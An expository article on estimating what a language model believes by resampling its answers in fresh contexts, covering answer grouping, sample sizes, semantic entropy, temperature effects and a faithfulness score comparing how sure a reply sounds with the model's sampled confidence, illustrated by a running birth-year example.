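# Estimating what a language model believes by resampling its answers, and checking its claims against the result

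## Asking a model the same question many times

A large language model asked the same factual question several times, each time in a new conversation, often gives answers that differ in substance as well as wording. Since about 2022, researchers have used how often each answer appears as evidence about the model. For example, a model has a settled answer about someone's birth year if it gives the same year in nineteen of twenty replies, but not if its replies are spread over several years. The model's belief distribution is the share of replies that give each answer, with answers grouped by meaning, though it is disputed whether "belief" is the right word.

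One can use this distribution to check what a model claims about itself. Suppose a model states with complete certainty that a person was born in 1961, but gives another year in a third of its replies. It has overstated its confidence, even if 1961 is correct. The check doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it also works on questions that nobody has answered yet.

Suppose, as a running example, that someone asks a model for a person's birth year 20 times. The model answers 1961 thirteen times, 1962 five times and 1958 twice. The true year is 1962.

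### How a model produces an answer

Models handle text as tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens (Hydari and Iqbal, *The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total of the exponentiated scores. A decoding procedure then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the longer text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes this as a loop of predicting, adding and predicting again.

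Most systems pick each token by a weighted random draw, which is the main reason one question gets different answers. Suppose that after "The birth year is" a model gives 1961 a probability of 0.65, 1962 a probability of 0.25 and 1958 a probability of 0.10 (treating each year, for simplicity, as a single token). Over many runs, about 65% of the replies will continue with 1961. Sampling is the practical way to estimate how likely each answer is, because nobody can list every possible reply. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of just 20 tokens.

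Each token a model generates becomes part of the text that determines the next, so an early difference between two runs affects what follows. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a school arithmetic problem. A cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM model took the most probable token at every step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two randomly sampled runs also subtracted the last 15 miles and got the right answer, 25. So the answer a model gives when it always takes the most probable token may not be the one it gives most often when sampled repeatedly.

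Temperature is the setting that governs how random the draw is. If p(x) is the model's own probability for token x, then at temperature T the decoder draws with probability

$$p_T(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_i p(x_i)^{1/T}}$$

The formula leaves the probabilities unchanged at T = 1. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains that temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution towards the most likely token, while temperatures above 1 flatten it. In the birth-year example, the shares of 65%, 25% and 10% become roughly 85%, 13% and 2% at a temperature of 0.5, and roughly 50%, 31% and 19% at a temperature of 2. The same model would therefore look nearly certain at 0.5 and quite unsure at 2. Sampling at 1 estimates the model's own probabilities, and a published share is hard to interpret unless the temperature is reported with it.

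Sampling at T = 1 also occasionally produces very improbable tokens that derail the text. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. This improves the prose, but it can also remove a rare answer, such as 1958, from the count.

A model's output sometimes changes between runs even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the most probable token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Computers round when they add, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, which depends partly on what other requests the hardware is processing at the time. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a change in the last digit can change which one ranks first. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities and found it negligible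 for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Unfortunately, the interesting questions have answers in that middle range, as 1961 and 1962 both are.

### What counts as asking again

A model's context is all the text it receives before it writes the next token. It includes the question, the operator's hidden instructions, the earlier conversation, any documents or search results, and the part of the reply the model has already written. A fresh context is a new conversation that contains the question but none of the model's earlier answers.

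Using a separate chat for each question matters because a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. If someone asks for the birth year 20 times in one chat, the model may repeat 1961 because it has already given that answer. It may also switch to 1962, since in human conversation a repeated question often signals that the first answer was wrong. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out that the models in their experiments could not distinguish tokens they had written from tokens someone else had supplied. Twenty answers from one chat should therefore be counted as one long sample rather than 20 separate ones.

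Opening a new chat window is not always enough either. Some products carry over memories from earlier conversations or search the web before replying, and the pages they find may have changed in the meantime. For such systems, Hydari and Iqbal advise freezing or replaying everything that goes into the context, including the retrieved material, the memory, and the list of tools. The model version has to stay fixed too. Both steps are needed for the spread of answers to reflect little besides the random draw.

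### Truth, repetition, wording and tone

Four different things are easy to run together here. For one reply in the birth-year example they look like this:

| | In the example |
|---|---|
| What is true | 1962 |
| What the model would answer if asked again | 1961 in about 65% of replies, 1962 in 25%, 1958 in 10% |
| What the model states in this reply | "The birth year is 1961." |
| How sure the reply sounds | Almost certain |

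The reply is false, but it gives the model's most frequent answer. Another run might have produced 1962, a true reply that the model would have contradicted in three quarters of the remaining runs. A third possible reply, "probably 1961, though I may be wrong", is as false as the original, but its hedging suits a model that gives 1961 only 13 times in 20.

A model's sampled confidence in a claim is the share of resampled answers that do not contradict it, here 0.65 for 1961. Much of the literature calls this "intrinsic confidence". A reply's decisiveness is how sure it sounds, measured as the probability a reader would give the claim judging only by its phrasing. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose that the two should match, so that "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and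 "I am uncertain" means it might well give a conflicting one.

Neither quantity shows whether an answer is true. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes named the correct protein mutation, G12C, and sometimes a neighbouring one, G12D. Repeating the question exposes that kind of error because the answer changes with the random draw, but it does not expose a misconception that the model picked up in training and repeats every time. Yona, Geva and Matias classify such confident errors as "honest mistakes", which can be fixed only by giving the model more knowledge.

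### Factual self-claims

A factual self-claim is a statement in which a model presents something as its belief or reports how confident it is. Three replies to the birth-year question show the range of such claims.

A plain assertion such as "The birth year is 1961" gives no probability and doesn't mention the model, but a reader will still take it as the model's belief, and the lack of a hedge makes it sound nearly certain.

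"I am 90% sure it is 1961" adds a stated confidence. This is the easiest of the three to check because the stated 0.90 can be compared directly with the 0.65 estimated from the repeated answers.

"I don't know" is harder to check because it gives no year to compare with the other answers. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, exclude such replies from their scores. Kadavath and colleagues offer one way to check the phrase, by defining how far a model knows an answer as the fraction of its replies, sampled at temperature 1, that are correct. In the example that fraction is 5 in 20, so "I don't know" looks like a fair description. But if the phrase means that the model gives no answer much more often than the others, it is misleading, since 1961 is by far the most common answer. An evaluator has to choose between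 these meanings before judging whether the model has described itself correctly.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can also be compared with the facts. A set of confidence scores is well calibrated if answers held with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so the model's 0.65 confidence in 1961, a wrong answer, doesn't show whether the model is well calibrated. To test that, one would have to collect a hundred answers with the same confidence and see whether about 65 were right. To calculate the expected calibration error, Kadavath and colleagues sort predictions by confidence into ten groups of equal size, compare the average confidence in each group with the share that came true, and average the gaps.

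Discrimination is the ability of a score to separate right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias use a simple example to show that a well-calibrated score may not discriminate. If a model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user decide which answers to trust. A score can also discriminate perfectly and be badly calibrated, as it would if every right answer scored 0.51 and every wrong one scored 0.50.

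The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and it reaches 1 when every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

Both properties concern how well confidence matches the facts. Whether a model's words match its own repeated answers is a separate question, and a hedge can meet one standard while failing the other. Yona, Aharoni and Geva imagine a model that has learned falsehoods from conspiracy channels and consistently repeats one of them. A hedge that reflected how often such claims are true would be well calibrated, but it would misrepresent the model's repeated answers, which are the same every time.

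### Other readings of confidence

Repeated sampling is one of several ways to estimate a model's confidence. Another is to look at the probability it assigns to each possible next token. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example that after "Lionel Messi is a", the token "footballer" may get most of the probability, whereas after "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions. The model can also write a percentage, such as "90%", in its reply, but that number is itself a claim that needs checking. Finally, one can show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and measure the probability it gives to "True".

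Repeated sampling and token probabilities can give different estimates of a model's confidence in the same answer. Some providers do not release token probabilities, whereas repeated sampling needs only the text of the replies. However, it requires running the model many times.

### Early history

The method was developed between 2022 and 2024, on models that are now obsolete. It began as a way to get better answers. Wang and colleagues drew 40 outputs per question and took the majority answer, a procedure they called self-consistency, which raised PaLM's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also found that the share of outputs agreeing with the majority correlated with accuracy, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. Later in 2022 Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained models to predict whether they would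 answer a question correctly. The predictions were good on familiar kinds of task but less well calibrated on new ones. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread after grouping those that mean the same, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. A month later, SelfCheckGPT compared each sentence of a reply by GPT-3 with 20 further replies drawn at temperature 1, on the reasoning that facts a model has learned will recur while invented ones will vary. Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy more widely in 2024. All of this work used repeated answers to predict whether a model was right. In the same year Yona, Aharoni and Geva instead drew 20 further answers to each question to check whether the model's first reply had sounded as confident as it should.

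## Turning repeated answers into a belief distribution

In the birth-year example, an evaluator estimates the belief distribution in four steps:

1. Write the prompt and keep it fixed, including any instructions or worked examples that come before the question. Fix the model version and the temperature as well, normally at 1.
2. Send the prompt N times, each time in a fresh context. Here N is 20.
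3. Sort the replies into answer classes, so that "1961" and "He was born in 1961" count as one answer.
4. Divide the number of replies in each class by N. This gives 13/20 = 0.65 for 1961, 5/20 = 0.25 for 1962 and 2/20 = 0.10 for 1958.

The arithmetic is trivial. Most of the trouble comes from sorting the replies badly or drawing too few of them.

### What the shares estimate

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the target a formal definition. They describe the sorting step as a collapsing function B, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns one of a finite number of classes. Write x for the prompt, z for a complete reply, and p(z | x) for the probability that the model produces exactly that string. The probability of answer class k is then

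$$\pi_x(k) = \Pr_{z \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}[B_x(z) = k] = \sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model who sang "Thriller". If the model writes "Michael Jackson" with probability 0.39 and "M. Jackson" with probability 0.19, its probability for the singer is 0.58.

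The evaluator can estimate this sum by counting replies, without listing the strings or knowing their probabilities. Each reply is a random draw from p(z | x), so the fraction of replies that B assigns to class k estimates π(k).

The evaluator chooses the grouping rule B, and the distribution depends on that choice. If B keeps only the decade, the same 20 replies give the 1960s a share of 0.90 and the 1950s a share of 0.10, and the model looks quite confident. Both distributions correctly describe the same behaviour at different levels of detail. A statement such as "the model is 65% confident" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompt, the temperature and the grouping rule.

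### Grouping answers by meaning

The simplest rule groups two replies only if their text is identical, usually ignoring spaces and capitalization. This works well for numbers. On mathematics problems, Nakkiran and colleagues extract the final answer with a text pattern, put it in a standard notation and compare it directly. With ordinary sentences, the rule separates answers that mean the same thing but are worded differently, which makes the model look less certain than it is. It rarely groups answers that mean different things, although it would merge Georgia the country with Georgia the American state.

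Two-way entailment groups replies by meaning, putting two in the same class if each entails the other. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A one-way check could group "born in 1961" with "born in the 1960s", because the first entails the second but not the reverse. Farquhar and colleagues test for entailment with general-purpose language models and with smaller models trained for this task.

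The rule can be too strict. In a case that Farquhar and colleagues report, Llama 2 Chat, a model from Meta, sometimes dated the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The year does not entail the day, so the procedure put these replies in separate classes and flagged the model as uncertain, although the replies did not contradict each other.

*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule that accepts any pair of answers with no contradiction in either direction. This rule would keep the two BSkyB answers together. The program goes through the answers in order, compares each one with the first member of every existing class, and opens a new class if none fits. With 20 answers and three classes, this takes fewer than 60 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 190. With a loose rule, the order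 of the answers can change the result. If "in the 1960s" comes first, 1961 and 1962 both join its class, but if "1961" comes first, 1962 gets a class of its own.

A third option is to use a capable language model as a judge. For sentence-length replies, Nakkiran and colleagues have Qwen3-14B-Instruct reduce each reply to a short answer, then decide whether two short answers to the question mean the same thing. This lets "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" count as the same answer. A judge can also use the question to tell which details matter, such as ignoring the day when only the year is relevant. But its mistakes are harder to predict than those of a fixed rule. If it shortens "1961, or possibly 1962" to "1961", the count omits the doubt. And if an evaluator switches to a newer judge, the shares may change even though the model under test has not.

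These differences can be large. Suppose eight of the thirteen replies for 1961 read "1961", three read "He was born in 1961" and two read "14 May 1961", while the other seven replies are bare years. Exact matching produces five classes, the largest with a share of 0.40. Strict two-way entailment groups the first eleven, for a share of 0.55, but leaves out the two full dates. Only a judge instructed to compare years groups all thirteen, for a share of 0.65.

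Cao and colleagues group the sampled answers, turn the distinct ones into the options of a multiple-choice question, and read off the probability that the model gives each option. When they skipped the grouping and listed every sampled answer as a separate option, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.11 across seven models and two sets of questions. This evidence is indirect because their score is the model's self-assessment, not a share of repeated answers, but duplicates split the probability similarly in both cases.

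Grouping also takes time. For the experiments in *SENECA* (2026), a paper on estimating entropy from small samples, generating the text took 30 to 35 hours of GPU time, while grouping it took about three days on a CPU.

### How many answers are enough

Another 20 replies to the birth-year question would probably not contain exactly thirteen votes for 1961. The standard error measures how much a share typically varies from one such set to the next:

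$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{20}} \approx 0.11$$

A common shortcut is to add and subtract two standard errors, but this works poorly for small samples and for shares near 0 or 1. If all 20 replies agreed, the standard error would be zero and the shortcut would imply perfect certainty. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

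$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}$$

For thirteen replies out of 20, the interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.82, so the model may give 1961 less than half the time, or four times out of five. The sample also does not firmly establish that the model gives 1961 more often than 1962. If the two years were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as thirteen to five would still occur in about 10% of such samples.

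A small sample can also miss rare answers. An answer with a true probability of 5% has a 0.95^20, or 36%, chance of not appearing in 20 draws. The same reasoning limits what an evaluator can conclude from agreement. Suppose all 20 answers are 1961, and let d be the total probability of every other answer. The chance of seeing none of those other answers is (1 − d)^20, which falls to 5% only when d reaches about 0.14, so 20 identical answers are compatible with a model that answers differently about one time in seven.

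| Number of answers | Standard error of a share of 0.65 | Chance of missing a 5% answer | Dissent that unanimity still allows (one-sided 95% bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 60% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 36% | 14% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 8% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.6% | 3% |

Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers per question in most of their tests, and Nakkiran and colleagues used 50. Ten can be enough for studies that average over thousands of questions, because the random errors largely cancel out, but it is too few to judge one claim by one model. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers.

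All of these figures account only for sampling error. If the grouping rule has split the answer 1961 into two classes, a thousand more replies will make the estimate very precise but won't correct the split.

### Semantic entropy

It is often convenient to reduce the distribution to a single number. Semantic entropy does this by applying Shannon's formula for uncertainty to the answer classes:

$$H = -\sum_k \pi(k)\,\ln \pi(k)$$

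With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. In the birth-year example,

$$H = -(0.65 \ln 0.65 + 0.25 \ln 0.25 + 0.10 \ln 0.10) \approx 0.86$$

The entropy is 0 when all replies agree. With three classes, it is highest when each has a third of the replies, at ln 3, or about 1.10. Raising e to the power of 0.86 gives 2.4, so the model's answers are about as spread out as if it were choosing evenly between two or three years. Bad grouping inflates the entropy, which is 1.46 for the exact-match classes from the earlier example, with shares of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10.

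Entropy leaves out some features of the distribution. Swapping the shares of 1961 and 1962 doesn't change it, so it can't show which answer is most common. It also doesn't determine how large the top answer's share is. A model that gives one year with probability 0.82 and nine others with probability 0.02 each has an entropy of 0.87, almost the same as in the example, though its top answer has a much larger share. Finally, the formula treats all classes as equally different, whether the rival to 1961 is 1962 or 1861.

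Entropy can be high even when a model knows the answers, because a model that knows hundreds of right answers to a question may give a different one each time. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, assembled 131 questions with many acceptable answers, including one with 722. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that entropy has another drawback for checking a particular claim, because it measures the model's uncertainty about the question and is the same whichever answer the model gave. The replies "1961" and "1958" both get a score of 0.86, even though the model gives "1961" far more often.

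Entropy estimated from a small sample also tends to be too low. Counting assigns zero probability to any answer that didn't appear in the sample, even though the model might sometimes give it. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) calls the total probability of such answers the missing mass. In a simulation in *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025), a sample contained only 141 of 1,000 possible outcomes. The missing mass of the other 859 was less than 5%, but leaving them out caused most of the error in the entropy estimate.

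The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the share of replies whose answer appears exactly once. If two of 20 replies are one-offs, the estimate is 2/20, or 10%. A sample with many one-offs would probably turn up more new answers if it continued. The original birth-year sample has no one-offs, so its estimate is zero. Suppose that one of the two replies of 1958 had been 1960 instead. Plain counting then gives an entropy of 0.93. The Chao–Shen estimator, an entropy formula used in ecology to measure diversity, scales down the observed shares to make room for the missing mass and gives extra weight to the rare classes. This raises the entropy to 1.12. Changing a single reply can therefore determine whether there is any correction for unseen answers, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the correction with 20 answers.

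McCabe and colleagues tested such corrections on five models and four sets of questions. They computed entropy from ten answers and compared it with a reference value based on 100 answers and the model's own probabilities. Plain counting underestimated entropy on average. Their variant of the Chao–Shen estimator had the smallest average squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set, and it cut the error by half or more on a set of biomedical questions. However, the reference is itself an estimate, and their method only roughly estimates the number of possible answers, by dividing the number observed by the share of probability that the sample covers. In the simulation with 1,000 outcomes, this would give only about 148, even with the exact missing mass. The correction seems to help in practice, but it cannot recover a long tail of rare answers. *SENECA* notes that, in general,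 no entropy estimator is unbiased.

### Getting by with fewer samples

An evaluator can learn more from each reply if the model's developer or host reveals the probability of each token. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses these probabilities in a Bayesian estimator of semantic entropy. The estimator weights every distribution that could have produced the replies by its plausibility, instead of treating the observed shares as the distribution.

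The starting point is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of shares. Suppose there are K possible answers, and answer j has appeared c_j times. The method adds a small constant α to every count, including those of answers that have not appeared yet. With N replies in total, the expected entropy is

$$E[H] = \psi(N + K\alpha + 1) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{c_j + \alpha}{N + K\alpha}\,\psi(c_j + \alpha + 1)$$

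where ψ is the digamma function, a smooth function that grows roughly like a logarithm. For the counts 13, 5 and 2, with α = 1 and three possible answers, this gives 0.88, close to the plain estimate of 0.86. If there are two further answers that the sample missed, it gives 1.11. The assumed number of answers clearly matters a great deal, and nobody knows it in advance. Ciosek and colleagues estimate how likely each number is from 200 training questions and average over the possibilities.

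They then add the string probabilities. If the model has produced the reply "1961" and assigns that exact string a probability of 0.5, the class containing it must have a probability of at least 0.5, since other wordings can only add to it. The method discards every distribution that violates such a bound. Even one reply can therefore be informative, because if its probability is close to 1, the entropy must be close to 0. The program can also vary the number of replies by question, sampling until the remaining uncertainty about the entropy is small enough, so it draws more replies for hard questions than for easy ones.

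Ciosek and colleagues tested the method on three models, using 1,000 questions from each of four datasets and 100 stored replies per question. To detect wrong answers as well as Farquhar and colleagues' method, it needed on average 59% as many samples, or about six replies instead of ten. The benefit was largest for very small samples. For Llama 2 on trivia questions, the Bayesian estimator reached an AUROC of 0.74 with two replies, compared with 0.67 for plain counting. With five replies, the AUROCs were 0.76 and 0.73.

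Fadeeva and colleagues replace random sampling with beam search, which extends several partial replies in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. This produces, say, ten different strings, each weighted by its probability divided by the total for all ten. To assess a particular answer, the method compares it with each string and takes the weighted average of the differences in meaning.

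Short answers often repeat. When Fadeeva and colleagues drew ten random replies to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, 30 to 50% of the replies with two to four tokens duplicated an earlier one. Plain counting needs these duplicates, since it estimates the share of 1961 at about 0.65 from the thirteen times that answer appears. But if the probability of the string is already available, generating it again adds no information.

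Beam search leaves out every string beyond the top ten. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that beam search gives a more accurate estimate than random sampling whenever the M strings it finds hold more than 1 − 1/(2√M) of the total probability. For ten strings the threshold is 84%, which only 23% of the trivia questions met. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and beam search usually did better in their experiments anyway. Its scores stopped improving at about five strings on trivia questions and two on multiple-choice questions, while scores from random sampling rose more slowly. They don't report what percentage of samples this saves, so their result can't be compared directly with the 41% reduction from the Bayesian method. The advantage of beam search shrank as answers grew longer, and had nearly disappeared at about seven tokens. Longer answers have more possible wordings, each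 with a small probability, so ten strings may cover little of the total probability.

The experiments on both methods measured how well a score separated right answers from wrong ones, not how accurately it recovered each answer's share. An evaluator who wants to know whether 1961 has a share of 0.65 or 0.80 therefore can't assume that six replies will estimate it as well as ten. Neither method works in its full form if the provider hides the token probabilities.

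### Temperature, refusals and reasoning

Some choices change the distribution itself, so that more samples only give a better estimate of a different quantity.

Lowering the temperature usually makes the leading answer look stronger, but it can also change which answer leads. This happens because low temperatures favour the most probable string, which may not express the most probable answer. Suppose, for simplicity, that each reply is a single token, and that a model has one wording for 1961, with probability 0.4, and six for 1962, each with probability 0.1. At temperature 1, the year 1962 leads by 0.60 to 0.40. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of each wording, which gives 0.16 for 1961 and 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 for 1962. After rescaling, 1961 leads by 0.73 to 0.27.

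If string probabilities are available, they can be used to partly undo the effect of temperature. Fadeeva and colleagues sampled at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.7 and weighted each reply by its probability raised to the power 1 − 1/T, which approximately restores the shares at temperature 1. No single temperature performed best across their models and datasets. Several of the studies, including those of McCabe and colleagues and of Ciosek and colleagues, sample the repeated answers at temperature 1 but the answer being checked at temperature 0.1. That answer is close to the model's most probable string, and users who run the model at a higher temperature will often see a different one.

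An evaluator can count refusals as a separate class or drop them. Suppose the 20 replies had been eight of 1961, three of 1962, one of 1958 and eight of "I don't know". Counting refusals gives 1961 a share of 8/20, or 0.40, which estimates the probability that the model says 1961. Dropping them gives 8/12, or 0.67, which estimates the probability that it says 1961 given that it names a year. Both are legitimate, but a reader who sees only 0.67 would not know that the model declined to answer 40% of the time. Dropping refusals also leaves only twelve replies, which raises the standard error to 0.14. It is safest to publish the refusal rate next to the shares.

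Other filters have the same effect. Nakkiran and colleagues found that some models worked through mathematics problems step by step even when the prompt asked for only the answer. They discarded the long replies, so their figures for that prompt describe only the replies that followed the instruction.

Reasoning before the answer changes the distribution most of all. Let r stand for the reasoning text that the model writes first. The probability of answer k is then an average over all the reasoning the model might produce:

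$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,\pi_{x,r}(k)$$

π_{x,r} is the distribution of final answers once the reasoning is fixed. It often puts nearly all its probability on one answer. In the cyclist problem from Wang and colleagues, a model that has written that it will subtract 20 from 60 will almost certainly answer 40. Most of the variation comes from the reasoning, so each draw has to generate new reasoning. An evaluator who keeps one piece of reasoning and resamples only the last line will get nearly identical answers, even if the model would reason differently on another draw.

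The distribution with reasoning can differ greatly from the one without it. On school mathematics problems, Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned first, their most frequent answer was almost always right, but they gave it well below 100% of the time. They argue that a model usually can't predict which answer it will reach before it starts on a hard problem, but can for a question such as the capital of France. Neither distribution is the model's "real" one, so the repeated answers should be produced in the same way as the claim being checked, with fresh reasoning each time if the model reasoned first and without reasoning if it answered at once.

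## Scoring what the model says against its own distribution

An evaluator can check a claim against the sampled replies by comparing how often the model would contradict the claim if asked again with how sure the claim sounds. In 2024, Yona and colleagues scored both from 0 to 1, so that an evaluator can subtract one from the other.

### Sampled confidence

Let A be the claim under test, and let A₁ to A_k be the claims in k further replies to the same question. The model's sampled confidence in A is

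$$\operatorname{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[A \text{ contradicts } A_i]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for a contradiction and 0 otherwise. In the birth-year example, seven of the 20 replies contradict 1961, so the model's sampled confidence in 1961 is 1 − 7/20 = 0.65.

For a bare year, the sampled confidence equals the share of its answer class, but for a vaguer claim it can be quite different. "Born in the 1960s" conflicts only with the two replies of 1958, so its sampled confidence is 0.90, although none of the 20 replies used those words. The sampled confidences of different claims therefore need not add up to 1.

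Yona and colleagues count contradictions because two-way entailment would treat an extra detail as a disagreement, as it did with the BSkyB dates. But vague claims score very well on this measure. "Born in the twentieth century" would have a sampled confidence of 1. That score describes the model fairly, but an evaluator who ranked models on it alone would favour the least informative ones.

Refusals cause a worse problem, because Yona and colleagues instruct their judge to return "no contradiction" if either answer avoids the question. In the earlier variant with eight replies of 1961 and eight of "I don't know", only the other four replies contradict 1961, so the sampled confidence of 1961 is 0.80. Its share of the replies is only 0.40 if refusals are counted and 0.67 if they are dropped. A model that says 1961 once and then refuses 20 times has a sampled confidence of 1.

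### Decisiveness

The decisiveness of a claim A in a reply R to a question Q is

$$\operatorname{dec}(A; R, Q) = \Pr[A \text{ is true} \mid R, Q]$$

where the probability is a reader's, based only on the phrasing. Yona and colleagues estimate it with a judge model, which strips the hedges from the reply, writes out the bare claim and assigns it a number. Their prompt includes worked examples about the episode in which a television character becomes a profiler. An answer that begins "I think" gets 0.8. An answer that offers two episodes as alternatives becomes two claims, and the example gives such a claim 0.5.

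These numbers are meant to match how people read hedges. Yona and colleagues tested this by inserting phrases such as "highly likely" into 100 answers and comparing the judge's scores with a survey in which people assigned probabilities to the same phrases. The two generally agreed. However, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, ran a similar test on 300 answers and found a correlation of only 0.210 for the 2024 setup. Their own prompt, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, reached 0.665. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, report 0.884 for short answers with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

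Judging contradictions seems to be much easier than judging decisiveness. When Yona and colleagues labelled the contradictions for 100 examples themselves, the resulting confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with the judge's. Decisiveness scores are therefore less reliable than confidence scores, and a faithfulness score from the 2024 setup isn't directly comparable with one from a later setup.

A model might use "perhaps" differently from most people but still use it consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) therefore interprets each hedge by averaging the model's sampled confidence across the sentences in which the model uses it. If a model says "perhaps" in three sentences with sampled confidences of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, then "perhaps" means 0.8 for that model.

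This is a weaker standard, since an ordinary user doesn't know the model's private dictionary. It also works only if the dictionary is stable. Liu and Cohan check this by estimating the averages on one set of questions and applying them to another.

### The faithfulness score

If a reply R makes n claims, its faithfulness is

$$F(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left|\operatorname{dec}(A_j) - \operatorname{conf}(A_j)\right|$$

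The table applies this to the birth-year example, where the true year is 1962. It assigns a flat statement a decisiveness of 1.

| Reply | Decisiveness | Sampled confidence | Faithfulness | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1961" | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | No |
| "Probably 1961, though I may be wrong" | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.95 | No |
| "1962" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| "In the 1960s" | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes |
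| "Either 1961 or 1962" | 0.5 for each year | 0.65 and 0.25 | 0.80 | Yes |
| "1961", from a model that always answers 1961 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

Of the five replies from the original model, the hedged one has the highest score although it is false, and the flat "1962" has the lowest although it is true. The last row has the same words as the first but a perfect score, so measuring a sentence's faithfulness requires sampling from the model that produced it.

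The score for "Either 1961 or 1962" depends on how the judge extracts claims. If the judge extracts two claims with a decisiveness of 0.5 each, the gaps are 0.15 and 0.25, and the score is 0.80. If it extracts the single claim that the year is one of these two, the sampled confidence and the score are both 0.90.

The score also doesn't show whether a model hedges too much or too little. A reply hedged so heavily that readers give 1961 a probability of only 0.3 has a faithfulness of 0.65, the same as the flat statement. An evaluator who wants to distinguish the two errors should keep the sign of the gap.

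### Averaging over many questions

The most obvious score, a model's average faithfulness over a set of questions, depends heavily on how often the model is confident. Suppose a model never hedges, and its sampled confidence is 0.95 on 90 questions and 0.25 on ten others. Its average faithfulness is 0.88, which looks good even though the model gives no warning when it is unsure.

Yona and colleagues therefore give every level of confidence equal weight. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG:

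$$\text{cMFG} = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim U[0,1]}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[F(R) \mid \operatorname{conf}(R) = v]\,\big]$$

The evaluator sorts the replies into ten bins by sampled confidence, averages the faithfulness within each bin, and then averages across the bins. In the example, weighting the two confidence levels equally lowers the score from 0.88 to 0.60.

A speaker who never hedges has a faithfulness equal to its sampled confidence, v. The average of v between 0 and 1 is 0.5, so that is the speaker's cMFG. Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for any speaker who ignores its own confidence, including one who chooses its decisiveness at random. This is right for a speaker who flips a coin between total certainty and total disbelief, but not in general. If a speaker always uses the same decisiveness c, its cMFG is

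$$1 - \int_0^1 |c - v|\,dv = 1 - \frac{c^2 + (1-c)^2}{2}$$

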